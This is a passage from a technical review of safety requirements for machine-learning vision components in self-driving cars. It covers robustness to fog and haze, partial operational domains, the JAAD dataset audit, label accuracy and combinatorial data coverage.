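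These limits have several weaknesses as safety requirements:

- The requirement for correct answers compares a model only with itself. In an example by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 identifies one in three original images correctly and the same share of brightened ones, and so passes. Engineers still need an absolute threshold such as MLR1.
- Testers need the original image to calculate visual change. They can do this for a photograph with artificial frost, but not for one taken through a frosted lens.
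- Drivers can watch a sign for several seconds, and usually recognise more than people who see it for a fifth of a second. The limits may therefore be too lenient.
- The limits depend on the size of the experiment, because more participants would reveal smaller drops in accuracy. They also depend on the images. For frost, the limit for correct answers was 0.61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.84 on the larger photographs.

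Human ability is a reasonable benchmark for what a model should handle, but engineers cannot use it to determine which conditions the car will encounter. For example, people see poorly in thick fog, but a car that drives in it still has to stop at stop signs.

### Finding the level at which the model fails

Another approach is to make conditions worse until the model misses its threshold. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, present a tool for this. It adds artificial haze to an image by changing every pixel x to

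x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its density. At 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 it is a single solid colour.

In the AMLAS journal article, Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented curve on which the stop-sign detector violates MLR1 once ε exceeds 0.5. If the fog in normal operation never gets denser than that, engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog.

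For that argument they have to convert ε into something they can measure on a road. In real fog, the loss of light increases with distance. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains, so for a sign at distance d,

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

| Visibility | ε for a sign at 20 metres | ε for a sign at 80 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 350 metres | 0.16 | 0.50 |
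| 100 metres | 0.45 | 0.91 |

For a sign 80 metres away, a limit of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. Fog is often much thicker than that. The conversion is approximate because the tool applies the same haze to near and distant parts of the image.

Engineers should establish the expected range of fog before they see the model's test results. If they end the range at 0.5 because the model fails there, the requirement cannot show that the model is inadequate. They can still use the failure level to set operating limits, such as having the car slow down or hand over control when visibility drops below 350 metres.

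The DeepCert experiments also show why developers should not choose a model by its accuracy on unaltered images alone. Paterson and colleagues trained six classifiers to read German speed-limit signs. On unaltered images, the best classifier was 98.8% accurate and the runner-up 98.4%, but the runner-up did better once ε exceeded about 0.7.

Both models remained accurate on one class of sign at almost any level of haze, because they output that class even for an image of solid haze. A test using only those signs would have rated the models as highly robust, even at haze levels that hid the sign completely.

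### What a proof of local robustness covers

Testing an image at one level of haze doesn't rule out a failure at a lower level, but formal verification can cover the whole range. DeepCert gives a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) the network's equations, a range of haze from 0 to some maximum, and the condition that a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no solution exists, no haze within that range can change the model's answer for that image. If one exists, the solver has found a failure.

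Such a proof is called local because it covers only one starting image and changes to that image. It does not cover another photograph of the same sign taken from a slightly different angle.

Most local proofs concern small pixel changes instead of haze. They establish that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a given amount, each in any direction. Paterson and colleagues compared both kinds of robustness for two small models, 1A and 1B. The table gives the smallest change that caused an error for three of the signs:

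| Test image | Pixel change, 1A | Pixel change, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, model 1B tolerates pixel changes three times as large as model 1A does, but less haze. On image 114, the two models tolerate equally large pixel changes, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze as 1B.

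The mismatch comes from the size of the changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.002 is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. White haze with a density of 0.6 changes a black pixel by 0.6, or 300 times as much. A proof for small pixel changes therefore doesn't cover haze. It does cover countless faint patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, most of which weather never produces.

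Proving robustness to haze directly avoids this problem, but the proof applies to real haze only as far as the formula describes it accurately. The computation required is another limit. Paterson and colleagues ran the proofs on their two least accurate models, which read 82% and 85% of unaltered signs correctly, and the AMLAS journal article acknowledges that such methods do not yet scale to many industrial networks. On all 30 images that Paterson and colleagues checked, the proof gave the same failure level as the ordinary test, so it added only certainty about the haze levels between those tested.

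### Separate requirements, partial domains or one distribution

AMLAS treats performance and robustness as two types of requirement, each with its own claim in the safety argument. The separation is partly presentational, since MLR2 has no threshold of its own and refers back to MLR1.

In the lane-centring case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues deliberately depart from this by attaching each performance requirement to one or more partial operational domains (PODs), which are subsets of the ODD such as a highway in sunshine. Engineers start with one POD and create others by varying its attributes, for example by replacing sun with rain, until the PODs together cover every part of the ODD that matters to the model. They also record which attributes they left out as irrelevant, so that a reviewer can compare the result with the full ODD.

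With PODs, thresholds can differ between conditions, which is useful because the same error can be more dangerous in some conditions than in others. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of missing a speed-limit sign, which is riskier on a busy highway than on an empty one.

Engineers have to define the union carefully. Suppose one POD is rain in daylight and another is a dry road at night. Together they include rain and darkness, but neither includes rain at night. Shahbeigi and colleagues represent PODs as trees of attributes and merge the trees into one. The merged tree would contain all four attributes and could look complete, even though no requirement covered rain at night.

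Pai takes a third position, that a lack of robustness is a gap in the defined ODD and input distribution. Aviation engineers already treat fragile conventional software in this way, as a sign of inadequate requirements. If a network fails in unusual glare, the engineers should have included glare in the distribution, along with its frequency. Failures in glare then count towards the network's total error, which Pai proposes to divide into two parts:

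total error = error from lack of robustness + error from poor generalisation.

For the runway-sign network, the total must not exceed 0.124. Pai leaves to future work how to divide that total between the two parts and how to measure the first part.

This approach counts every failure against a single budget, so the total can hide frequent failures in a rare condition. As with the undetectable signs, a network that missed every sign in a type of glare that affects 1% of approaches could meet the limit of 0.124 while the component far exceeded its failure budget.

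This network would fail a threshold set for each POD if glare had its own POD. Such thresholds also remove the need to know how common each condition is, because a network that misses at most 10% of images in every POD misses at most 10% in any mixture of them. Engineers could combine the two ideas by defining an input distribution within each POD, as Pai recommends for the whole ODD, and limiting the error in each one.

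### Situation coverage

PODs need a systematic source of conditions. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose one for faults and other disturbances that degrade a car's camera. Situation coverage measures how many of the distinct situations a system may face its engineers have considered. The authors list 22 causes of degradation, give each two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and combine the states within each of five groups:

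| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each situation becomes a POD with its own requirement. For instance, the first row of the grid for use requires the detector to identify pedestrians at 50 metres with none of the faults in that group.

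The expert judgements in this position paper are illustrative. In four of the five groups, the grid size is the product of the numbers of states, so no situations were removed as impossible. The full grid for the use group would have 144 situations, and removing those in which an impact leaves the camera in its proper place gives 108. But the paper lists two more dependencies in that group, one between lens scratches and obstructions and one between the vehicle's dynamic settings and a misplaced camera. If all three dependencies were strict, only 70 situations would remain.

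The 252 situations also exclude every combination of faults from different groups. A scratched lens never appears with low light or a saturated sensor, although bright light scattering off a scratch may be worse than either problem alone. Including all such combinations would give about 81 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the question of which PODs matter most to future work.

Some of the states have circular definitions. The paper describes a "low" level of lens scratches as tolerable for the AI and a "high" level as one that impairs object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians reliably despite "high" scratches would then contradict the definition of "high". Engineers would have to define the levels physically, for example by the share of the lens that the scratches cover.

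The choice of causes also needs care. The method excludes faults that only slow the camera down or make it drop images, because these do not alter the content of an image. But Pai's aircraft needs six detections in 12 images, and lost images leave fewer chances to reach six, so such faults need a requirement on the whole component. Temperature, by contrast, can alter the content of an image but could be wrongly left out. The lane-centring study suggests that ambient temperature may not matter for lane detection, while the situation coverage paper lists extreme temperature as a cause of camera degradation. Heat can therefore affect the camera's image of a lane marking even though it hardly changes the marking itself.

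### Pooled results and unlisted conditions

Even a long list of conditions gives little protection if testers pool the results. Suppose 5% of the stop-sign detector's test frames show heavy fog. If it finds 40% of signs in those frames and 98% in the rest, its overall recall is 95.1%, which satisfies SR1. But in heavy fog it would miss the sign in most frames on every approach. MLR2 allows this if "over the features and ranges" means an average across the table. It should require the detector to meet the threshold separately for each level of each feature, and for any combination that engineers consider dangerous.

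The same problem can occur within a category. A detector may meet its threshold in heavy fog overall but fail in heavy fog with the headlights on. In the DeepCert experiments, a little haze was enough to make a model misclassify some signs of one class, although it performed well on the others. Paterson and colleagues suggest looking for features that the misclassified images share, which could reveal a condition missing from the list.

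Checklists from outside the project also help, because they depend less on what the project's own experts remember. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,470 ways in which computer vision can go wrong, and judged 954 relevant to changes in single images. But they could test only changes that software could generate. Two standard collections offered 50 kinds of change, and the final selection had eight, each for a different checklist entry, which left more than 99% of the relevant entries without a test.

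An unlisted condition is especially dangerous inside the ODD, because the car enters its fail-safe mode or hands over to the driver only when it leaves the ODD. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that showing an ODD to be complete is still a research problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect engineers to discover relevant attributes late, and to update the PODs and requirements when they do. A broad requirement such as RQ2 is useful alongside a specific one such as MLR2, because a detector that fails in a condition missing from the table still violates RQ2, and the engineers then have to add that condition.

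## Stating relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

MLR2 requires the stop-sign detector to work in rain, fog and poor light. The detector can learn to do this only if its training images include those conditions, and testers can check it only if the test images include them too. In stage 3 of AMLAS, engineers therefore turn the ML safety requirements into data requirements, which state the properties that the images and their labels must have. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on four properties:

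- Relevance is how closely the data match the system and the environment in which it will operate.
- Completeness is how fully the data cover the ranges of conditions in the robustness requirements.
- Accuracy is how correct the data are, especially the labels.
- Balance is how the samples are distributed, for example between pedestrians and cyclists or between midday and dusk.

Paterson and colleagues later narrowed balance to the number of samples in each class and left conditions such as light to completeness.

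When the team later checks its data sets against the requirements, it may accept a shortfall if it gives a reason. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of missing footage of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, a scene that is important for safety but impractical to film.

### The 14 data requirements for the crossing

For the pedestrian crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the following data requirements, shortened here:

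| Property | Data requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | RQ4: images show a road from a vehicle's perspective | Operational design domain |
| | RQ5: crossings are of a type found on UK roads | Operational design domain |
| | RQ6: pedestrians are of a type that may use UK crossings | Operational design domain |
| | RQ7: the image format is representative of the car's sensors | The car's camera |
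| | RQ8: the camera position is representative of the car's | The car's camera |
| Completeness | RQ9: sufficient range of environmental factors | RQ2 (all situations) |
| | RQ10: sufficient range of pedestrians | RQ2 |
| | RQ11: sufficient range of distances, up to that needed for the decision to stop | RQ1 (50 metres) |
| | RQ12: sufficient range of levels of occlusion | Partly hidden pedestrians |
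| | RQ13: sufficient range of examples of the effects of system failures | RQ3 (component failures) |
| Accuracy | RQ14: boxes include the entire pedestrian | RQ1.2 (position within 50 cm) |
| | RQ15: boxes are at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does so | Keeping free space free |
| | RQ16: all pedestrians are correctly labelled | RQ1.1 (at most 1 miss in 5 frames) |
| Balance | RQ17: comparable representation of each relevant class and feature | Operational design domain |

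The reasons for the accuracy requirements are the most specific. If a label leaves out a pedestrian's arm, a detector that agrees with the label could pass the test even though its position error exceeds 50 centimetres. If labellers overlook pedestrians, the detector may learn to overlook them too. But no calculation links the numbers at one level to those at the next. For example, RQ1.1 allows one missed frame in five, while RQ16 allows no missing labels.

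The requirements also do not specify which data set they apply to. Hawkins and colleagues expect the development, internal test and verification data to meet the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because these data should contain an unusually large share of difficult cases. If RQ17 applied to the verification data, testers who added 500 images of half-hidden children would have to add similar numbers of easy images.

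### The 2020 audit of JAAD

Gauerhof and colleagues trained their detector on JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a public collection of videos filmed from cars, and then compared the collection with their requirements. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, explain that they created it to study how drivers and pedestrians respond to each other. It has 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, about four in five of them from the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk. The audit had these results:

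| Requirements | What JAAD contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4, RQ5 | No UK locations and no pelican crossings (a British type with signals that pedestrians operate) | Not met |
| RQ6 | Children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour or ethnicity, and no umbrellas or waterproof jackets | Not met |
| RQ7 | Image resolution compatible with the car's camera | Met |
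| RQ8 | Cameras just below the rear-view mirror instead of just above it | Met |
| RQ9, RQ10 | Some rain and snow, various ages, heights and walking speeds, and groups of up to 11 people, but no fog, no sunset and nobody running | Partly met |
| RQ11 | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car, with few beyond 50 metres | Not met |
| RQ12 | Some pedestrians partly hidden by gates or cars | Undecided |
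| RQ13 | No images affected by system faults | Not met |
| RQ14 to RQ16 | Little information on how labellers drew the boxes and none on how anyone checked them | Undecided |
| RQ17 | Little information on how many samples show each feature | Undecided |

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public data set such as JAAD is not sufficient for their scenario. They suggest synthetic images for some of the gaps, such as missing weather, but consider new filming at UK crossings a better solution for RQ5. The next year, Hawkins and colleagues were more lenient, calling JAAD "clearly relevant" to detecting pedestrians and asking only for a justification of its limited range of crossings.

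The audit's overall conclusion is sound, but some details are not. Gauerhof and colleagues write that each of the 25 videos of suitable crossings yields about 82,000 images. A 15-second clip at 30 images a second has only 450, so the 25 videos contain at most 11,250 images, many of them nearly identical. The 82,000 figure matches the total that *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) gives for the whole collection.

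Some of the gaps may also be smaller than the audit suggests. Kotseruba and colleagues mention pedestrians in hooded jackets or with umbrellas, and a few clips filmed facing the sun at sunrise or sunset. Both accounts could be right if Gauerhof and colleagues examined only the 25 crossing videos, but they do not say so.

Gauerhof and colleagues, by contrast, accepted RQ7 on too little evidence. It is meant to exclude cameras whose lenses distort the image, darken its corners or add coloured fringes differently from the car's lens. They checked only the resolution, even though they point out elsewhere in the paper that JAAD's makers used consumer cameras, which are not typical of self-driving cars. RQ7 should have stayed undecided until someone had compared the lenses.

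### The detector's miss rates

The detector's miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm levels, was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It varied greatly with their height in the image and with how much of them was hidden:

| Height in pixels | In full view | 25% to 75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75 to 100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
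| 100 to 200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200 to 400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400 to 600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The paper's text gives 46.78% as the rate for all pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall. According to the detailed results, that figure applies only to pedestrians in full view, so the rate for all of them is probably higher.

The detector did worst on small pedestrians. The audit of RQ11 showed that JAAD has few distant pedestrians, and this shortage may be a cause, but small figures are also harder for any detector. To separate the two causes, developers would have to add images of distant pedestrians, retrain the detector and measure it again.

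A dataset can include a condition without covering every relevant form of it. In snow, the detector missed 39.30% of the smallest fully visible pedestrians, a lower rate than in the data as a whole. But the snow in these images was lying on the ground, so the result is not evidence of how the detector performs in falling snow.

These miss rates date from 2020 and come from a detector based on SqueezeNet, a small neural network, so they do not indicate what current detectors can do. JAAD is still in use. For example, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) uses it to test predictions of whether a pedestrian will cross. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection has advanced through better architectures and models that can find objects outside a fixed list of classes.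 It also reports that detectors' scores depend heavily on the quality of the labels in the test data, which makes any single current miss rate hard to interpret.

People relabelled four standard collections of images. In KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, the original labels left out 41.5% of visible objects. Many of the missing objects were small or in areas that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new labellers identified with confidence, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original number. The ranking of detectors hardly changed with the new labels, so the old ones may be good enough for choosing between models. But a safety requirement sets an absolute threshold, and whether a detector meets it can depend on which labels the testers use.

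### What a correct label contains

RQ14 requires a box to include the entire pedestrian, but does not specify whether this includes hidden parts. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian who would otherwise be 60 pixels tall. One labeller may draw a 30-pixel box and another a 60-pixel box, and both could claim to follow RQ14. If the car using the detector estimates distance from box height, a detector trained on the shorter boxes would place the pedestrian at twice the true distance.

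Paterson and colleagues require the box around a stop sign to contain the whole sign, "irrespective of any obscuration". Labellers can do this because they know the shape of a stop sign. For the half-hidden pedestrian, they would have to guess where the feet are, even though RQ15 allows the box to be at most 6 pixels too tall. A reviewer could check the guess only against other frames of the video that show the whole person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest instead recording a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway. This suits the hazard better, but that point may be hidden too.

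JAAD also has boxes that cover several people. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) describes three kinds of box: one for pedestrians whose behaviour the labellers recorded, one for bystanders, and one for groups in which individuals were hard to tell apart. A box around a group is usually much more than 10% larger than any one member needs. Gauerhof and colleagues could therefore have recorded RQ15 as failed instead of leaving it undecided.

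Labellers also need to know who counts as a pedestrian. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, used two questions to recheck KITTI's pedestrian labels. Eleven people judged whether the object in each box was a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. The researchers multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". If 10 of 11 chose the first and 8 of 11 the second, the label would be a 66% probability of a pedestrian (0.91 × 0.73).

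Simple questions make labellers more consistent, but a definition of "pedestrian" that excludes people who are sitting or lying down would be dangerous at a crossing. It would leave out someone in a wheelchair and someone who has fallen, and the car has to stop for both. A label definition for the crossing should include every person on or near it, whatever they are doing.

### How far labels can be trusted

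Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their own earlier labels. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, attribute such changes to "concept evolution", in which a person's idea of a category shifts. The 81% figure does not transfer to street images, because the participants were nine machine-learning experts and the subject of a web page is vaguer than the outline of a pedestrian. Concept evolution might still affect the labelling of street images. For example, a labeller may count people pushing bicycles as pedestrians in the morning and as cyclists in the afternoon. Kulesza and colleagues developed a tool that improved consistency by letting labellers group doubtful items and decide on them as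 a group.

Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 pedestrians are visible, but the labellers overlook 100 of them, mostly small or half-hidden. The detector finds 855 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 40 of the 100 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 95%, but its real recall is 89.5%. The 40 correct detections without a label also count as false alarms.

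The recheck of KITTI found that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Software that searches for such errors missed up to 66% of them, so it cannot replace human checks. But careful labelling is slow, and each box in the recheck took an average of 104 seconds to draw and 125 seconds to check. JAAD has about 390,000 boxes, according to *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (2018). Drawing and checking them at that rate would take about 25,000 hours, although labellers can save much of that time by reusing boxes from one frame to the next.

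Even the 2026 study did not achieve the perfection that RQ16 requires. At least 11 people judged the class of each object, yet the new KITTI labels left out 11.6% of visible objects. A usable version of RQ16 would limit the share of missed objects and set a minimum object size, for example that labels may miss at most 1% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall.

Hawkins and colleagues support their case for accurate labels with a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. They report that a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when labels from a majority vote of three retinal specialists were replaced with labels the same specialists gave after discussing their disagreements.

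That figure is hard to reconcile with the results in the study itself. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, did not train their model on the discussed labels. They trained it on about 1.7 million images with ordinary labels, and used discussed labels for 3,737 images to make design choices and for another 1,958 to test the result. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a model that separates sick from healthy eyes perfectly and 0.5 for guessing. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

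| Model | AUC with majority-vote labels | AUC with discussed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Older model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Changing only the test labels lowered the older models' scores but did not change the final model's score. The final model also had more training data and a different architecture, so we cannot credit its improvement to the labels alone. Engineers should not expect better labels to cut a pedestrian detector's errors by 30%.

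The study does show how test labels can hide missed cases. The majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists recognised after discussion. A model that flagged only the other 185 cases would have a real recall of 88%, but it would score 95% against the majority vote, which also counted 10 images that the specialists later graded as mild or healthy. The study also shows that teams can limit the cost of careful labelling, because the images used for design choices, whose labels were settled by discussion, amounted to only 0.22% of the training images. A team with a limited budget could likewise label its test images most carefully.

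### A limit on the labels or on the model

The 2020 paper lists RQ15, the rule that boxes may be at most 10% too large, as a data requirement. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use the same sentence as an ML safety requirement, so there it limits the boxes the model draws. The sentence fits both uses because it refers to all boxes "produced" without specifying whether a labeller or the model produces them.

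The two uses call for different fixes. If a label is too large, someone redraws it, but if the model's boxes are too large, developers have to change the model or its training. A team that checks the sentence only against the labels could wrongly believe it has tested the model.

The tolerances also compound, because testers compare the model's box with a label that may be wrong. If the label is 10% too wide and the model's box is 10% wider than the label, the model's box is 21% too wide. To enforce a 10% limit on the model, testers need labels with a tolerance tighter than 10%. If labels are at most 2% too wide, testers could accept boxes up to 7.8% wider than the label, since 1.02 × 1.078 ≈ 1.10.

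As a model requirement, the sentence also needs to be combined with others. A model could meet its size limit by drawing boxes that contain only the pedestrian's head, or by drawing no boxes at all. The separate AMLAS requirements for accuracy and position have to exclude such models.

As with the stop signs, limiting the error in the box's size does not keep the error in distance within its limit if the car estimates distance from the box. A box 10% too tall would make a pedestrian 50 metres away seem about 4.5 metres too close, which is nine times the error RQ1.2 allows. The car in the example has a stereo camera, which can measure distance directly, but JAAD was filmed with single-lens cameras, so its videos cannot show whether the detector meets RQ1.2.

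### Requirements that cannot fail

All five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range". A data set with no foggy images clearly fails RQ9, but RQ9 sets no threshold for whether one foggy image is enough, or a thousand. The audit reached firm results where a requirement had an endpoint, such as the 50 metres on which RQ11 is based, or where JAAD had no examples, as with system faults.

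For RQ12, Gauerhof and colleagues observed that some pedestrians are partly hidden and that developers could create more such images, but did not decide whether the existing ones suffice. *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* reports that 18% of JAAD's bounding boxes are tagged as partially occluded and 11% as heavily occluded, but RQ12 sets no threshold against which to judge these figures. RQ17 also lacks a threshold, so "comparable representation" could allow a ratio of three to one, or even ten to one.

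Some of the examples in AMLAS are easier to check. One requires X-ray images to be representative of those from machines of types A, B and C in UK hospitals, so a reviewer can reject an image from a type D machine. Another requires patients whose levels of bilirubin, a substance measured in liver tests, range from 5.13 to 32.49. Two patients, one at each end of the range, would meet that requirement. A completeness requirement therefore needs to specify a minimum number of samples within the range as well as the range's limits, and choosing that number is a separate problem.

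RQ5 has a different defect. It requires the crossings in the data to be of UK types, so a collection that shows only zebra crossings would pass. Gauerhof and colleagues failed JAAD because it has no pelican crossings. That is a lack of completeness, yet none of the completeness requirements mentions types of crossing. Paterson and colleagues similarly require all road signs in the images to be UK signs. They propose to meet this requirement by removing irrelevant signs from German images, but removing signs cannot supply missing UK signs.

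The relevance requirements also allow images they should exclude. JAAD contains a few clips filmed at night, and RQ4 to RQ8 do not rule them out, although the car is meant to drive itself only in daylight.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that words such as "sufficiency" are subjective and need a reference for comparison. They found only one framework that provides such a reference. It lists the concepts that matter in a domain, with their variations, and checks how many appear in the data set. For UK roads, the list should include pelican crossings and wheelchair users. The check would show that these are missing from the data set, but not how many images of them the detector needs.

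### What the justification report would contain

AMLAS can be defended against the charge of vagueness because Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate report to justify that the data requirements are sufficient for developing a model that meets its safety requirements. Engineers could define "sufficient" in that report. However, neither the guidance nor the later journal article includes a worked example of such a report, and Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their requirements but almost no quantities.

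For RQ11, the report could start with the height in pixels of a pedestrian 50 metres from the car's camera. It would then state how many different people the data must show at about that distance, and at how many different crossings. Developers could support those numbers by training the detector on increasing numbers of these images and plotting its miss rate at 50 metres. If the miss rate was still falling steeply at the chosen number, that number would be too low. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest similar graphs for synthetic images. They also propose comparing the detector's performance on groups and on individuals, and adding images of groups if it does worse on them.

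For RQ16, the report would state what share of pedestrians the labels may miss and show that the detector's measured miss rate would still be accurate enough to compare with its limit.

The team needs data for these experiments before it has finished specifying the data. Gauerhof and colleagues recommend public datasets for such exploratory work. JAAD could help with partly hidden pedestrians, but it has too few distant pedestrians for the RQ11 experiment, so the team would have to film a small pilot set first.

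The justification matters most for the verification data. A good independent test should reveal poor development data, because the model will fail it. But a detector that cannot detect pedestrians in fog will pass if the verification data contain no fog. AMLAS calls for a separate justification of the verification data in stage 5, and this justification also needs numbers in place of "sufficient".

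## How complete and how balanced the data must be

Engineers can make a phrase such as "sufficient range" testable by counting combinations of conditions. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require images of "each viable combination" of the features in their robustness table, which gives up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. They expect completeness for every class of sign, so a detector for 43 types of sign would need to cover up to 74,304. Hawkins and colleagues reach 16,856 in a similar example with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration. They use this grid to find gaps, such as having no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and ask engineers to explain why each gap is acceptable. They don't expect most teams to fill the whole grid.

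The word "viable" needs a definition, because a team that took it to mean "likely" could exclude rare but possible combinations of conditions and so improve its coverage without collecting more images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using full-beam headlights in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This combination is possible within the operating domain but unlikely to appear in ordinary driving data.

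Paterson and colleagues also describe a much weaker check than their requirement calls for. The only shortfall they report is too few images with high levels of rain, which they can find by counting images for one value of one feature. Four images are enough to show every value of every feature in the table once.

### Covering pairs and triples

Software testers have a compromise between four images and 1,728. They cover every pair of values, or every triple, without covering every full combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a data set as

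coverage = (distinct *t*-way combinations in the data) / (all valid *t*-way combinations),

where *t* is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. For the six stop-sign features, the numbers are:

| What the data must cover | Combinations to cover | Fewest images | Share of the 1,728 full combinations in that many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 21 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Every pair | 183 | At least 16 | At most 0.9% |
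| Every triple | 847 | At least 64 | At most 3.7% |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 | 100% |

Covering every pair of levels requires at least 16 images because rain and fog alone form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and each image shows only one of them. The reduction compared with the full grid grows with the number of features. Adding snow with four levels and lens dirt with three would increase the full grid to 20,736 combinations, but the lower limit for covering pairs would still be 16 images.

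A set of images that covers every pair can still miss some triples. For example, Paterson and colleagues identify a partly hidden sign in fog and low light as a difficult combination. The set would include fog in low light, a hidden sign in fog and a hidden sign in low light, but might never show all three together. A set of 16 images can contain at most 320 of the 847 triples.

Testers of ordinary software accept this because experience shows that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Cody and colleagues cite that evidence but point out that a learned model may need more than one test of each combination. Two photographs of a stop sign in the same fog and light can differ in thousands of ways that the table does not record.

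### Coverage in a feature space

Engineers can also use a neural network to create some of the categories. Cody and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They reduced the compressed form to two numbers and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. Each image then had four features: its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region.

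They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits, tested it on rotated ones, and compared the pairs of feature values in the two sets:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from the rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from the upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

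Cody and colleagues present the third column as a rebuttal to critics who had found no correlation between coverage and error, and its values do rise as accuracy falls. But a team checking whether its training data cover the conditions of use needs the last column, where the values stay between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 95% to 17%.

Coverage was more useful for sorting individual images. At 15 degrees, the classifier was 96% accurate on images whose pairs all appeared in the upright data, and 81% accurate on the rest. Engineers could use this split to find difficult test images. But it is poor evidence that the covered images are safe, because at 45 degrees 83% of the images counted as covered and the classifier got about half of those wrong.

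The result also depended on the choice of features. Without the autoencoder's regions, coverage and error were not correlated, because a digit's loops and darkness hardly change when it is rotated. But the regions have no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot ask a film crew for more images from a particular region the way they could ask for more signs in fog.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

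Paterson and colleagues use synthetic images to fill a gap in their data for heavy rain. The usefulness of such images depends on how well the software imitates the real condition. Hawkins and colleagues give a favourable case, a chest X-ray classifier that must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees. Developers can rotate each X-ray in one-degree steps, and the result is close to what a tilted patient would produce. However, the rotated copies of an X-ray all show the same patient, so they do not increase the variety of patients in the data.

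Rain and fog are harder to imitate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) left fog and snow out of their tests of pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* because they had few real images of these conditions and considered generated ones too unnatural. For example, software may lay a fog filter over a photograph without modelling how fog changes the scene.

Synthetic images count the same as real ones in a tally of combinations, so adding them closes the gap in the table whether or not the detector has improved. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require teams to identify how a simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. Teams can check this directly by training one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then testing both on real heavy rain. If the synthetic images cut the miss rate from 20% to 6% in synthetic rain but only from 20% to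 18% in real rain, the detector would have learned mainly how the software draws rain.

This test requires some real images of heavy rain, though fewer than training does. Paterson and colleagues would also alter images to create verification data when they cannot obtain real ones. If the same software added the rain to both training and verification images, a mistake in how it draws rain would go unnoticed. Data requirements can prevent this by setting separate minimums for real and synthetic images.

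### Three targets for balance

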